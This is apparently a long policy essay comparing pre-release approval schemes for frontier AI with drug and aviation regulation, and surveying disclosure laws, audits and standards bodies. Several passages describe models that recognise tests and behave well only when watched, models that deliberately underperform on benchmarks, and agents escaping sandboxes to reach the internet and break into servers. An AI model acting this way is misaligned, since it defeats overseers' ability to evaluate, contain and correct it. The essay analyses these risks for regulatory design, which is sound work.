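The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules should, among other things, be general, public and clear, and should apply only to future conduct. Neither of the government's actions against Anthropic met this standard very well, even though officials cited statutes for both. Each action named one company, and nobody could have known in advance what a developer had to do to avoid it.

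A critic can fairly ask why anyone would give more power over AI to a government that behaves like this. A licensing law could make the abuse worse. According to Anthropic's evidence in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the February sanctions put at risk contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The company could still sell to most of the world, but an official with the power to refuse it a licence could stop all its sales of a new model.

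The best reply is that the lack of an AI statute didn't protect Anthropic. Officials used powers that Congress had written for sabotage and exports, which provide little guidance on what makes an AI model too dangerous. A law with its own criteria would give judges a standard for reviewing officials' decisions. It would be an improvement only if those criteria were fairly precise, because a vague AI law would leave officials with as much discretion as they have now and give them stronger powers.

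Courts are the most obvious safeguard, but they often defer to the government on national security. The Washington majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Congress could narrow that deference by requiring written reasons and a hearing before a ban takes effect. For emergencies, it could borrow from the rules for federal judges, whose temporary orders generally expire after 14 days if issued without notice to the other side. Under such a rule, the government would have had to renew the June order and justify the renewal.

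**Legislatures** have to define the danger and decide who may act on it. They can also put an expiry date on the power.

The safeguard people most often forget is a limit on the state's own uses of AI. A government that regulates AI companies is also one of their largest customers, and it has an obvious reason to exempt itself. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts military and national security systems. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons has called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department wrote the directive and can rewrite it, much as a company can rewrite its own safety framework.

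The government's own view of what is lawful isn't always reliable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and for years a secret court approved it. A federal appeals court and Congress stepped in only because a leak exposed the programme in 2013. In 2015 the appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it soon afterwards.

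A company's right to refuse is also a safeguard. If the law sets a minimum for every developer and leaves companies free to be stricter, a firm that won't help with mass surveillance adds a check on the state while taking little away from anyone's legitimate say. The public would have the last word on what companies may not do to strangers, but wouldn't need it on everything they decline to sell. A government might reasonably want more power than that in a real emergency with only one capable supplier.

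### What the public wants

Surveys show strong support for rules and little trust in the people who would write them. In a spring 2025 survey of more than 3,000 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question paired safety with slower development, the answers are more informative than if people had been asked only whether they like safety. But the slowdown was abstract, and people might answer differently if it delayed a product they used every day.

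The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in August 2024 and found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Almost as many, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2025 Pew found Americans about evenly split on whether they trusted their country to regulate AI well. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were more trusting than Democrats.

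These surveys support general rules more clearly than they support broad discretion for officials. They all came before the attack on Hugging Face and the government's dispute with Anthropic, so opinion may have changed since.

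## How would approval before release work?

Hinton models pre-release approval on American drug law, under which a company needs one permission before it tests a drug on people and another before it sells the drug. His proposal copies the second, but the first may matter more for AI.

### How a drug gets approved

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trials. If the agency doesn't object within 30 days, the company may begin, according to the FDA. An objection, known as a clinical hold, delays or stops the trials. One reason for a hold is that the trials would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* counts 125 holds among 1,410 first applications in the year to September 2013, or about 9%. More than half of the drugs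 came off hold within a year.

The FDA's *Step 3* describes the trials, which usually have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find out how much of it the body can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and looks mainly at side effects. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients. It produces most of the safety data and tests whether the drug works. About 70% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get past it, as do 33% of those that enter Phase 2 and 25–30% of those that enter Phase 3, so 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

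The company then applies to sell the drug, normally with results from two large controlled trials it has run. FDA specialists check the trials and take six to ten months to decide, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models in a similar way. The process can take up to ten years from early development to approval, according to the Merck Manual.

Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial can miss a harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, for example, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

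### What happened with thalidomide

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was toxic, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then made companies send the FDA evidence that their drugs were safe. But a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the agency hadn't objected.

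Hinton cites thalidomide as a case of releasing a product first and suing afterwards. That is roughly what happened in Europe, but the United States never approved the drug. When the application reached Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved it, according to Clarke, in *50 Years*. Kelsey thought the safety data were incomplete and refused, despite pressure from the company. More than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe and Australia, were born with deformities. Hooper and Henderson (2024) acknowledge that her refusal spared countless American babies, although Hooper is also the author of a book called *Should the FDA Reject Itself?*

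Some American women still took thalidomide while the company's application was pending. The company had sent the drug to 1,200 doctors without telling the FDA, and the doctors gave it to patients. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA also had to actively approve a drug, so a company could no longer start selling one just because the agency hadn't objected in time. Proof of effectiveness wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked well enough as a sedative. The same law required the informed consent of people in trials, and the FDA soon began to require permission for the trials themselves. These two trial rules dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in America.

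The history of thalidomide supports Hinton's proposal better than his summary of that history does, because the country that withheld approval had far fewer victims. But Canada and the other countries had approved the drug, so having an approval authority isn't enough. Someone at the authority has to ask for better evidence and be able to resist the company.

### The same steps for a frontier model

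*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration whose approval procedure is based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. Review would begin before training, when a developer reports that it plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could also review smaller models with unusual designs, which might cover models like o1-mini.

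The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training data and the security of its data centres, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. At each point it tests the unfinished model. If the results are well above the prediction, the regulator can demand tighter security or pause the training. Developers have a reason to predict honestly, because predicting too much ability means paying for safeguards they don't need, while predicting too little risks a pause. A developer could still ask for a very wide margin of error, and under the proposal a regulator may have to allow one for a novel model.

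While the model trains, the regulator draws up a list of requirements and the developer plans a test for each. Aviation requirements can be very specific. For instance, a plane's emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger plane, had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard ones.

Nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* doesn't supply one, and it cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on how hard it is to make a list complete when the risks are new. A regulator can fairly easily set a maximum score on a test for biased answers, but writing a requirement for a danger nobody has thought of is much harder. A long list of precise requirements could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

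After training, the developer runs the tests and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator approves it and specifies how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards the developer must keep.

A developer that runs its own tests could hide a bad result, but a government would struggle to do all the testing itself. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to repeat some of the developer's tests without warning. Repeating a test costs far less for a model than for a drug, because the regulator doesn't need to find new patients.

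The aviation comparison is encouraging but incomplete. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but that count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had approved the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing.

### What happens after an update?

Approval rules would have to define when a changed model counts as a new one and needs its own review. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If each had needed a six-month review, the first would still have been waiting when the second was ready. But if updates needed no review, a developer could get a cautious version approved and then retrain it to be less cautious.

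Medical software has the same problem. Since 2022, American law has let medical device makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would go further and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

A frontier regulator could similarly have the developer rerun a standard set of tests after a small update and require a full review only after a large increase in ability. It would also have to watch for changes outside the model because, as Libnanews points out, a general model may receive new tools after release. A model that passed its tests when it could only write text might behave very differently once a company gives it a web browser and access to a bank account.

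### How many tests are enough?

Hinton wants "very good statistical evidence". To work out how much that would take, suppose the regulator requires a model to break a certain rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. Testers run *n* independent tests, and the model never breaks the rule. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean tests. If the model fails once, they need about 47,000 tests in total.

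Even large drug trials are too small to rule out rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a Phase 3 trial has a certain side effect, it could still affect up to 1 patient in 1,000. A developer can run 30,000 short tests of a chatbot in parallel, perhaps in a day, so it is easier to test AI for rare problems than a drug.

Approval before release is difficult because even rare failures add up once a model is popular. At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1,000 failures every day. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a break-in at a government agency. A single pass mark for every kind of failure would make little sense. To show that a model would fail less than once a day, testers would need 30 million tests without a failure. For a disaster that should happen less than once in 1,000 days, they would need 30 billion, so testing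 alone can't show that the worst failures are rare enough.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If testers run 300 tasks 100 times each, they have 30,000 results. But if the model always does the same thing on a given task, those results amount to only 300 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose requests at random. If 1 request in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds it can keep using it and post it online for others. A low average failure rate is therefore decent evidence that accidents will be rare, but weak evidence that deliberate misuse will be.

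### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, unlike a drug in a clinical trial.

Suppose a model breaks the rule in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary uses, ten times the limit. It recognises some of the 30,000 tests and never breaks the rule in those. The table shows how likely the model is to pass with no failures.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that reveal its ordinary behaviour | Chance of passing |
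|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 3,000 | 5% |
| 95% | 1,500 | 22% |
| 99% | 300 | 74% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them, and the regulator doesn't know how many it recognises. If the regulator knew that the model recognised 95% of them, the clean result would show only that the failure rate was below 1 in 500. If the model recognises every test, even 30 billion clean results are no evidence of how it will behave after release.

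Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on requests from real users, but they may find it hard to prove that a model was fooled. They can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, though it could have suspicions without mentioning them.

Another option is to release a model in stages, much as researchers test new drugs. If a service has 10 million uses a day and the developer sends 1% of them to the new model, the model gets 100,000 real uses a day and reaches 30,000 in about seven hours. The developer doesn't have to invent a realistic test. Early users would bear some risk, so they should know about it and agree to it, as patients in a trial must. Staged release works well for failures that people notice and can fix, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model would help someone start a pandemic or successfully hide its mistakes.

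### What would the approval cover?

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but the company can't freely advertise it for that. A general AI model has no single intended use, and the same model may write a student's essay, give advice about medicines and manage a company's servers.

This is a serious problem for Hinton's standard that a model should do more good than harm. To apply it fully, a regulator would have to add up the effects of millions of different uses, many of them not yet invented. It would also have to decide how many good essays make up for one piece of dangerous medical advice, which no trial could settle.

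The regulator could instead ask a narrower question, as the FAA does. The FAA decides whether a new plane meets safety requirements, not whether it will make the world better. An AI regulator could check whether a model poses a few severe dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping the systems meant to contain it. Approval wouldn't cover bad medical advice or job losses, so other laws would have to deal with those.

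The drug law of 1938 is a better pattern for that kind of approval than the law of 1962. Patients can't easily tell whether a pill cured them or they would have recovered anyway, so it makes sense for somebody else to check. But a programmer can usually see whether a model writes useful code.

But a regulator that ignored benefits would make some bad decisions, because a dangerous ability can also be valuable. A model that finds unknown security flaws could help hospitals fix them. The regulator could approve such a model only for certain users, much as some drugs need a prescription. *Certified Safe* suggests different categories of deployment with different requirements. OpenAI already limits Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group, and approval would make such limits mandatory for every developer.

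### What delay costs

Approval also delays good products. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag.

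Critics of the FDA argue persuasively that officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. If an official approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and newspapers report on them, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if a good drug had been approved sooner.

The evidence is less clear on how much the 1962 law reduced or delayed the supply of new drugs. The number of new drugs had started to fall before the law and fell in other countries too, although a comparison with Britain found a steeper decline in America. Some of the missing drugs were presumably ineffective, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. Getting drugs sooner also isn't always an advantage. British doctors prescribed the heart drug practolol, which the United States never approved, and it damaged some patients' eyes. In 1960, America would also have seemed to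 be lagging behind because it hadn't approved thalidomide.

Speeding up reviews can also make them worse. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the agency was to meet review deadlines. Approval times fell. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of the data.

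Delaying most AI models would probably do less harm than delaying a drug for an otherwise untreatable disease, because people can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. Suppose a new model is worth $10 million a day more to society than the old one. A 60-day review then costs $600 million, which is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by more than 6 percentage points. A 300-day review costs $3 billion and would need to reduce that chance by more than 30 points. Few models are likely to be that dangerous, so a slow review is hard to justify unless the possible harm is much larger than $10 billion.

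The speed of reviews would also depend on the number of applications. *Certified Safe* predicts that reviews will be quick because few models will exceed its threshold. But if more than 200 models exceed it by 2030, as Epoch AI projects, the regulator will have a long queue or need a higher threshold. It could also prioritize a model with an obvious medical benefit, as the FDA does with drugs for serious diseases.

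### Harm before release

A check at release would have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face. A much closer parallel is the permission required to begin drug trials, which exists because the trials themselves can hurt people.

An AI developer could have to get permission before it trains a very capable model or tests one without its usual safeguards. It would submit a plan showing what the model could reach, which software would monitor it and who could stop the test. The regulator would then have 30 days to object. If OpenAI had submitted such a plan, a reviewer might have noticed that its monitoring software didn't cover the hacking tests. But the plan might also have looked fine, because OpenAI thought its sandboxes would contain the agents.

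Requiring reports during the tests might have helped more. A drug company must tell the FDA about serious side effects that appear in a trial, and the agency can then stop the trial. If the law had required OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access that its staff noticed in late May, the regulator could have ordered a hold about six weeks before the attack. This works only if employees know what to report, and OpenAI's staff didn't grasp how serious the activity was until July. A rule that listed specific events, such as any unauthorised connection to the internet, wouldn't depend on their judgement.

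Developers would reasonably object that they run far too many experiments to wait 30 days for each. The regulator could approve a whole programme of tests and require extra review only when the developer wanted to go beyond it. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes certifying data centres in advance to train models up to a certain level of risk.

A weakness of the 30-day rule is that an overworked regulator in effect approves a request by missing the deadline. Congress ended a similar rule for drug sales in 1962. It might be wise to require an explicit decision for the most dangerous AI tests.

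Approval would be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug trial involves doctors and patients outside the company who can complain if something goes wrong, but employees may be the only people who know about an internal test of an AI model. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use among the main ways a developer could evade approval, and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

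### Bills that borrow from the design

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that resembles pre-release approval but sets no standard a model must pass. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights when asked. A developer could cooperate fully, get terrible results and still release the model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported a stricter rule than the text contains, saying the bill would keep a model off the market until it met safety criteria.

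The bill's ban also wouldn't cover a company's internal use of its own model, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The duty to take part starts earlier, when a developer takes steps towards a training run, so the government might learn about a dangerous model before release. But it couldn't use the bill to stop the company from running the model internally.

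The bill would fine a developer that broke these rules at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $365 million, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

The bill makes more sense as a way to find out what an approval law should require. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced.

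In May 2026 the Trump administration was also discussing a review of models before release that wouldn't necessarily block any of them, Hatheway reports. She argues that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. An executive order the following month asked developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Early access can still be useful if officials warn hospitals or banks about a new danger, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

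Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only in extreme cases. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Mehr News Agency, which relayed a Reuters report. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, but no official acting alone could suspend its development, release or internal use.

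The judge would protect companies from orders like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic's draft would also require the government to show that a model is dangerous, whereas drug law requires a company to show that its product is safe. A model could therefore go on sale when the evidence is unclear, which a drug can't.

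## What other laws could bind every developer?

American and European lawmakers have mostly passed lighter rules for frontier models than the approval requirement Hinton wants. Some laws make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and others add outside auditors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would back. Rules like these can bind every frontier developer, but most don't let anyone stop a release.

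### Disclosure laws

The first American law on frontier safety was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It mostly requires developers to explain what care they are taking, whereas an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them to take reasonable care. SB 53's history explains its more modest aims. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to work out how to regulate frontier models.

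SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to CalMatters. The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

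Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it launches and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. No inspector routinely checks compliance, but the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The governor got that ban removed in negotiations, so no official in New York or California can block a model's release under the state's frontier law.

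The EU AI Act is tougher. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the European Union must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began in August 2025.

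A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one accepted way to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models before selling it in Europe. Meta, which didn't sign, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe.

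### Companies that write their own rules

California's SB 53 turned the company safety framework from a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. The attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it. But the company still writes the framework and can change it. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law allowed the change but required Anthropic to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

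A dispute that same month showed another weakness. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as a high hacking risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

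A law like this gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to pause at a precise test score can break the law by failing to pause, while one that promises "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to sue. The most careful company may therefore face the most legal risk, contrary to what legislators wanted.

The usual remedy is for a public body to set minimum contents. Europe's Code of Practice does some of this, though Ansari cites a critic of the Act who thinks it still leaves private companies to define the most important risks. Disclosure is still useful, because SB 53 makes large companies announce and justify dropping a promise, which they could previously do quietly.

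### Paying someone to check

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law borrows heavily from California's and New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, with rules on what the auditor may see and what the company must publish (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

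Illinois's law requires developers to file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a victim can't use it to sue.

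An auditor can ask whether a company did what it promised or whether the promise was good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that members of Congress introduced in July 2026, assigns these jobs to different people. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version has three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents.
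- A developer that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An auditor checks each year whether it complies.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also hire a private verifier with a federal licence. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

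Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it. This is close to Hinton's standard of more good than harm, and it may allow more danger than he would like. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to society and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes, even if strangers bear most of the risk. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster would avoid this problem, though nobody can yet measure that chance well.

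Auditors also have to be willing to fail a client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that soon collapsed. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied a similar conflict of interest among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced pollution.

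The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. It may not fully apply to AI, because anyone with the right equipment can recheck a chimney's emissions, but even honest experts disagree about how to test a frontier model. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports a similar view from Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Schruers thinks lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and he suggests borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

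California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. The 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from victims' lawsuits. That protection would attract companies but weaken the threat of liability, so a lenient certifier could leave the public worse off than if there were none.

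### Regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private checkers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those results.
3. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which.
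4. The government measures the results and takes away the licence of a private regulator that fails.

This partly answers the objection that lawmakers know too little. Officials would need to know whether AI agents keep escaping, but not how to isolate them. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts, and one that found a cheaper way to keep models safe would win clients.

The danger is that companies will choose whichever regulator asks the least of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching results, which should work for self-driving cars because they have enough accidents to count, but works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 5% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% for the first group and 77% for the second. The government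 would probably see no catastrophes in either group, so it couldn't tell from the results that the second was five times as dangerous.

The government could count near misses instead, such as unauthorised connections to the internet. But companies would then have a strong reason not to report them, and somebody would still have to inspect their logs. The market may therefore need a public inspector after all, though a smaller one.

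### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026 and discussed it in an Economist interview that Hindustan Times ran as *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*. He wants an American body to test new models for safety before release. He thinks an industry club would not be enough, but an ordinary government agency would be too slow and lack the resources. Companies would fund the body, and it would spend much of its early effort on hiring good people.

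His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. It writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

Semafor reported that developers would give the AI body a new model 30 days before launch, and that the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. The scheme would be voluntary at first, but Hassabis expects it to become compulsory.

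The body would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores, with no compute threshold. This would cover small but very capable models like o1-mini, and would treat open-weight and closed models alike. But it would need good benchmarks. The Economist points out that most existing tests measure commercially useful skills, and few systematically examine whether a model ignores instructions or pretends to be less capable than it is. A model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks could avoid the frontier label and the safety tests that come with it.

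The plan is more likely to attract experts than a government agency on civil-service pay. It also suits the pace of the industry fairly well. OpenAI took about 11 weeks to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If five companies each launched a model that often, the body would have about two models to test at any time.

FINRA's record is mixed, though. Its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud, and Madoff had once sat on its board. The SEC missed the fraud too, so the case doesn't show that public regulators do better. But the AI body would regulate perhaps five to ten companies, while FINRA oversees thousands. If a company that paid a fifth of the AI body's budget threatened to leave during the voluntary phase, the staff would find the threat hard to ignore.

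The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can hand to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A body that blocked AI models would probably need similar government supervision, which could make it slower than Hassabis wants.

### One release under two systems

Suppose a company in California with $2 billion in revenue plans to launch a frontier model on 1 June 2027. In March, during internal tests, the model gets onto the internet without permission and breaks into a stranger's server, but nobody is hurt.

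Under SB 53, the company may not have to report the break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If the company did report the break-in, the state would know about it by April but still couldn't use SB 53 to stop the tests.

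In May the company finds that the model has reached a threshold in its own framework. It can add the safeguards it promised, postpone the launch, or loosen the framework and explain why. If it does none of these and launches anyway, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but users will already have the model. The European Commission could order the company to withdraw the model from Europe, but that would not directly affect customers in Texas.

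Hassabis's body wouldn't stop the March break-in either, because the company wouldn't have to hand over the model until 2 May. The body's testers would then have 30 days to discover that the model breaks into servers. In the voluntary phase, they could warn the company and its rivals, but the company could still launch on 1 June. If Congress had given the body compulsory powers by then, the body might be able to delay the launch.

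The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these American designs that might have applied to the tests in March. It lists loss of control as a reportable incident, and Trahan's summary mentions no injury requirement. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A swarm like the one in July 2026 might meet that standard, though a single break-in might not.

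### How general is each design?

| Design | Who it covers | What they owe | Who checks | Highest penalty | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sellers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documents, risk reduction, incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Yes, in the EU |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | A framework, model reports, incident reports | No routine check | $1 million per violation | No |
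| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A state office | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | A private auditor | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Reports, audits and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Auditors, verifiers and the Commerce Department | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
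| Regulatory markets | Whichever industry the government chooses | Oversight bought from a licensed private regulator | The private regulator, under government supervision | Up to the legislature | Up to the legislature |
| Hassabis's body | Laboratories whose models score high enough | The model, 30 days before launch | The body's own testers | None at first | Not at first |

None of the laws or bills in the table puts its full duties on all developers. Universities fall outside the American laws mainly because reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take more than half a million A100 chips running for a week. Exempting small companies from expensive paperwork is sensible, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion but had no revenue would avoid the framework and audit duties in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Congress could easily fix this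 by basing the exemption on spending alone.

In Europe, developers of open-weight models can skip part of the documentation if their models pose no systemic risk. The disclosure duties are workable for them, since publishing a report is no harder for an open model than for a closed one. But the 30 days before launch matter more for open models, because nobody can recall them after release.

These laws cover a broader range of uses, because they apply whatever customers want a model for. But they mostly deal with catastrophes, and they exempt some government activity. The EU Act has a military exemption, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity. So the Pentagon could use a model in a way that would alarm an auditor if anyone else did it.

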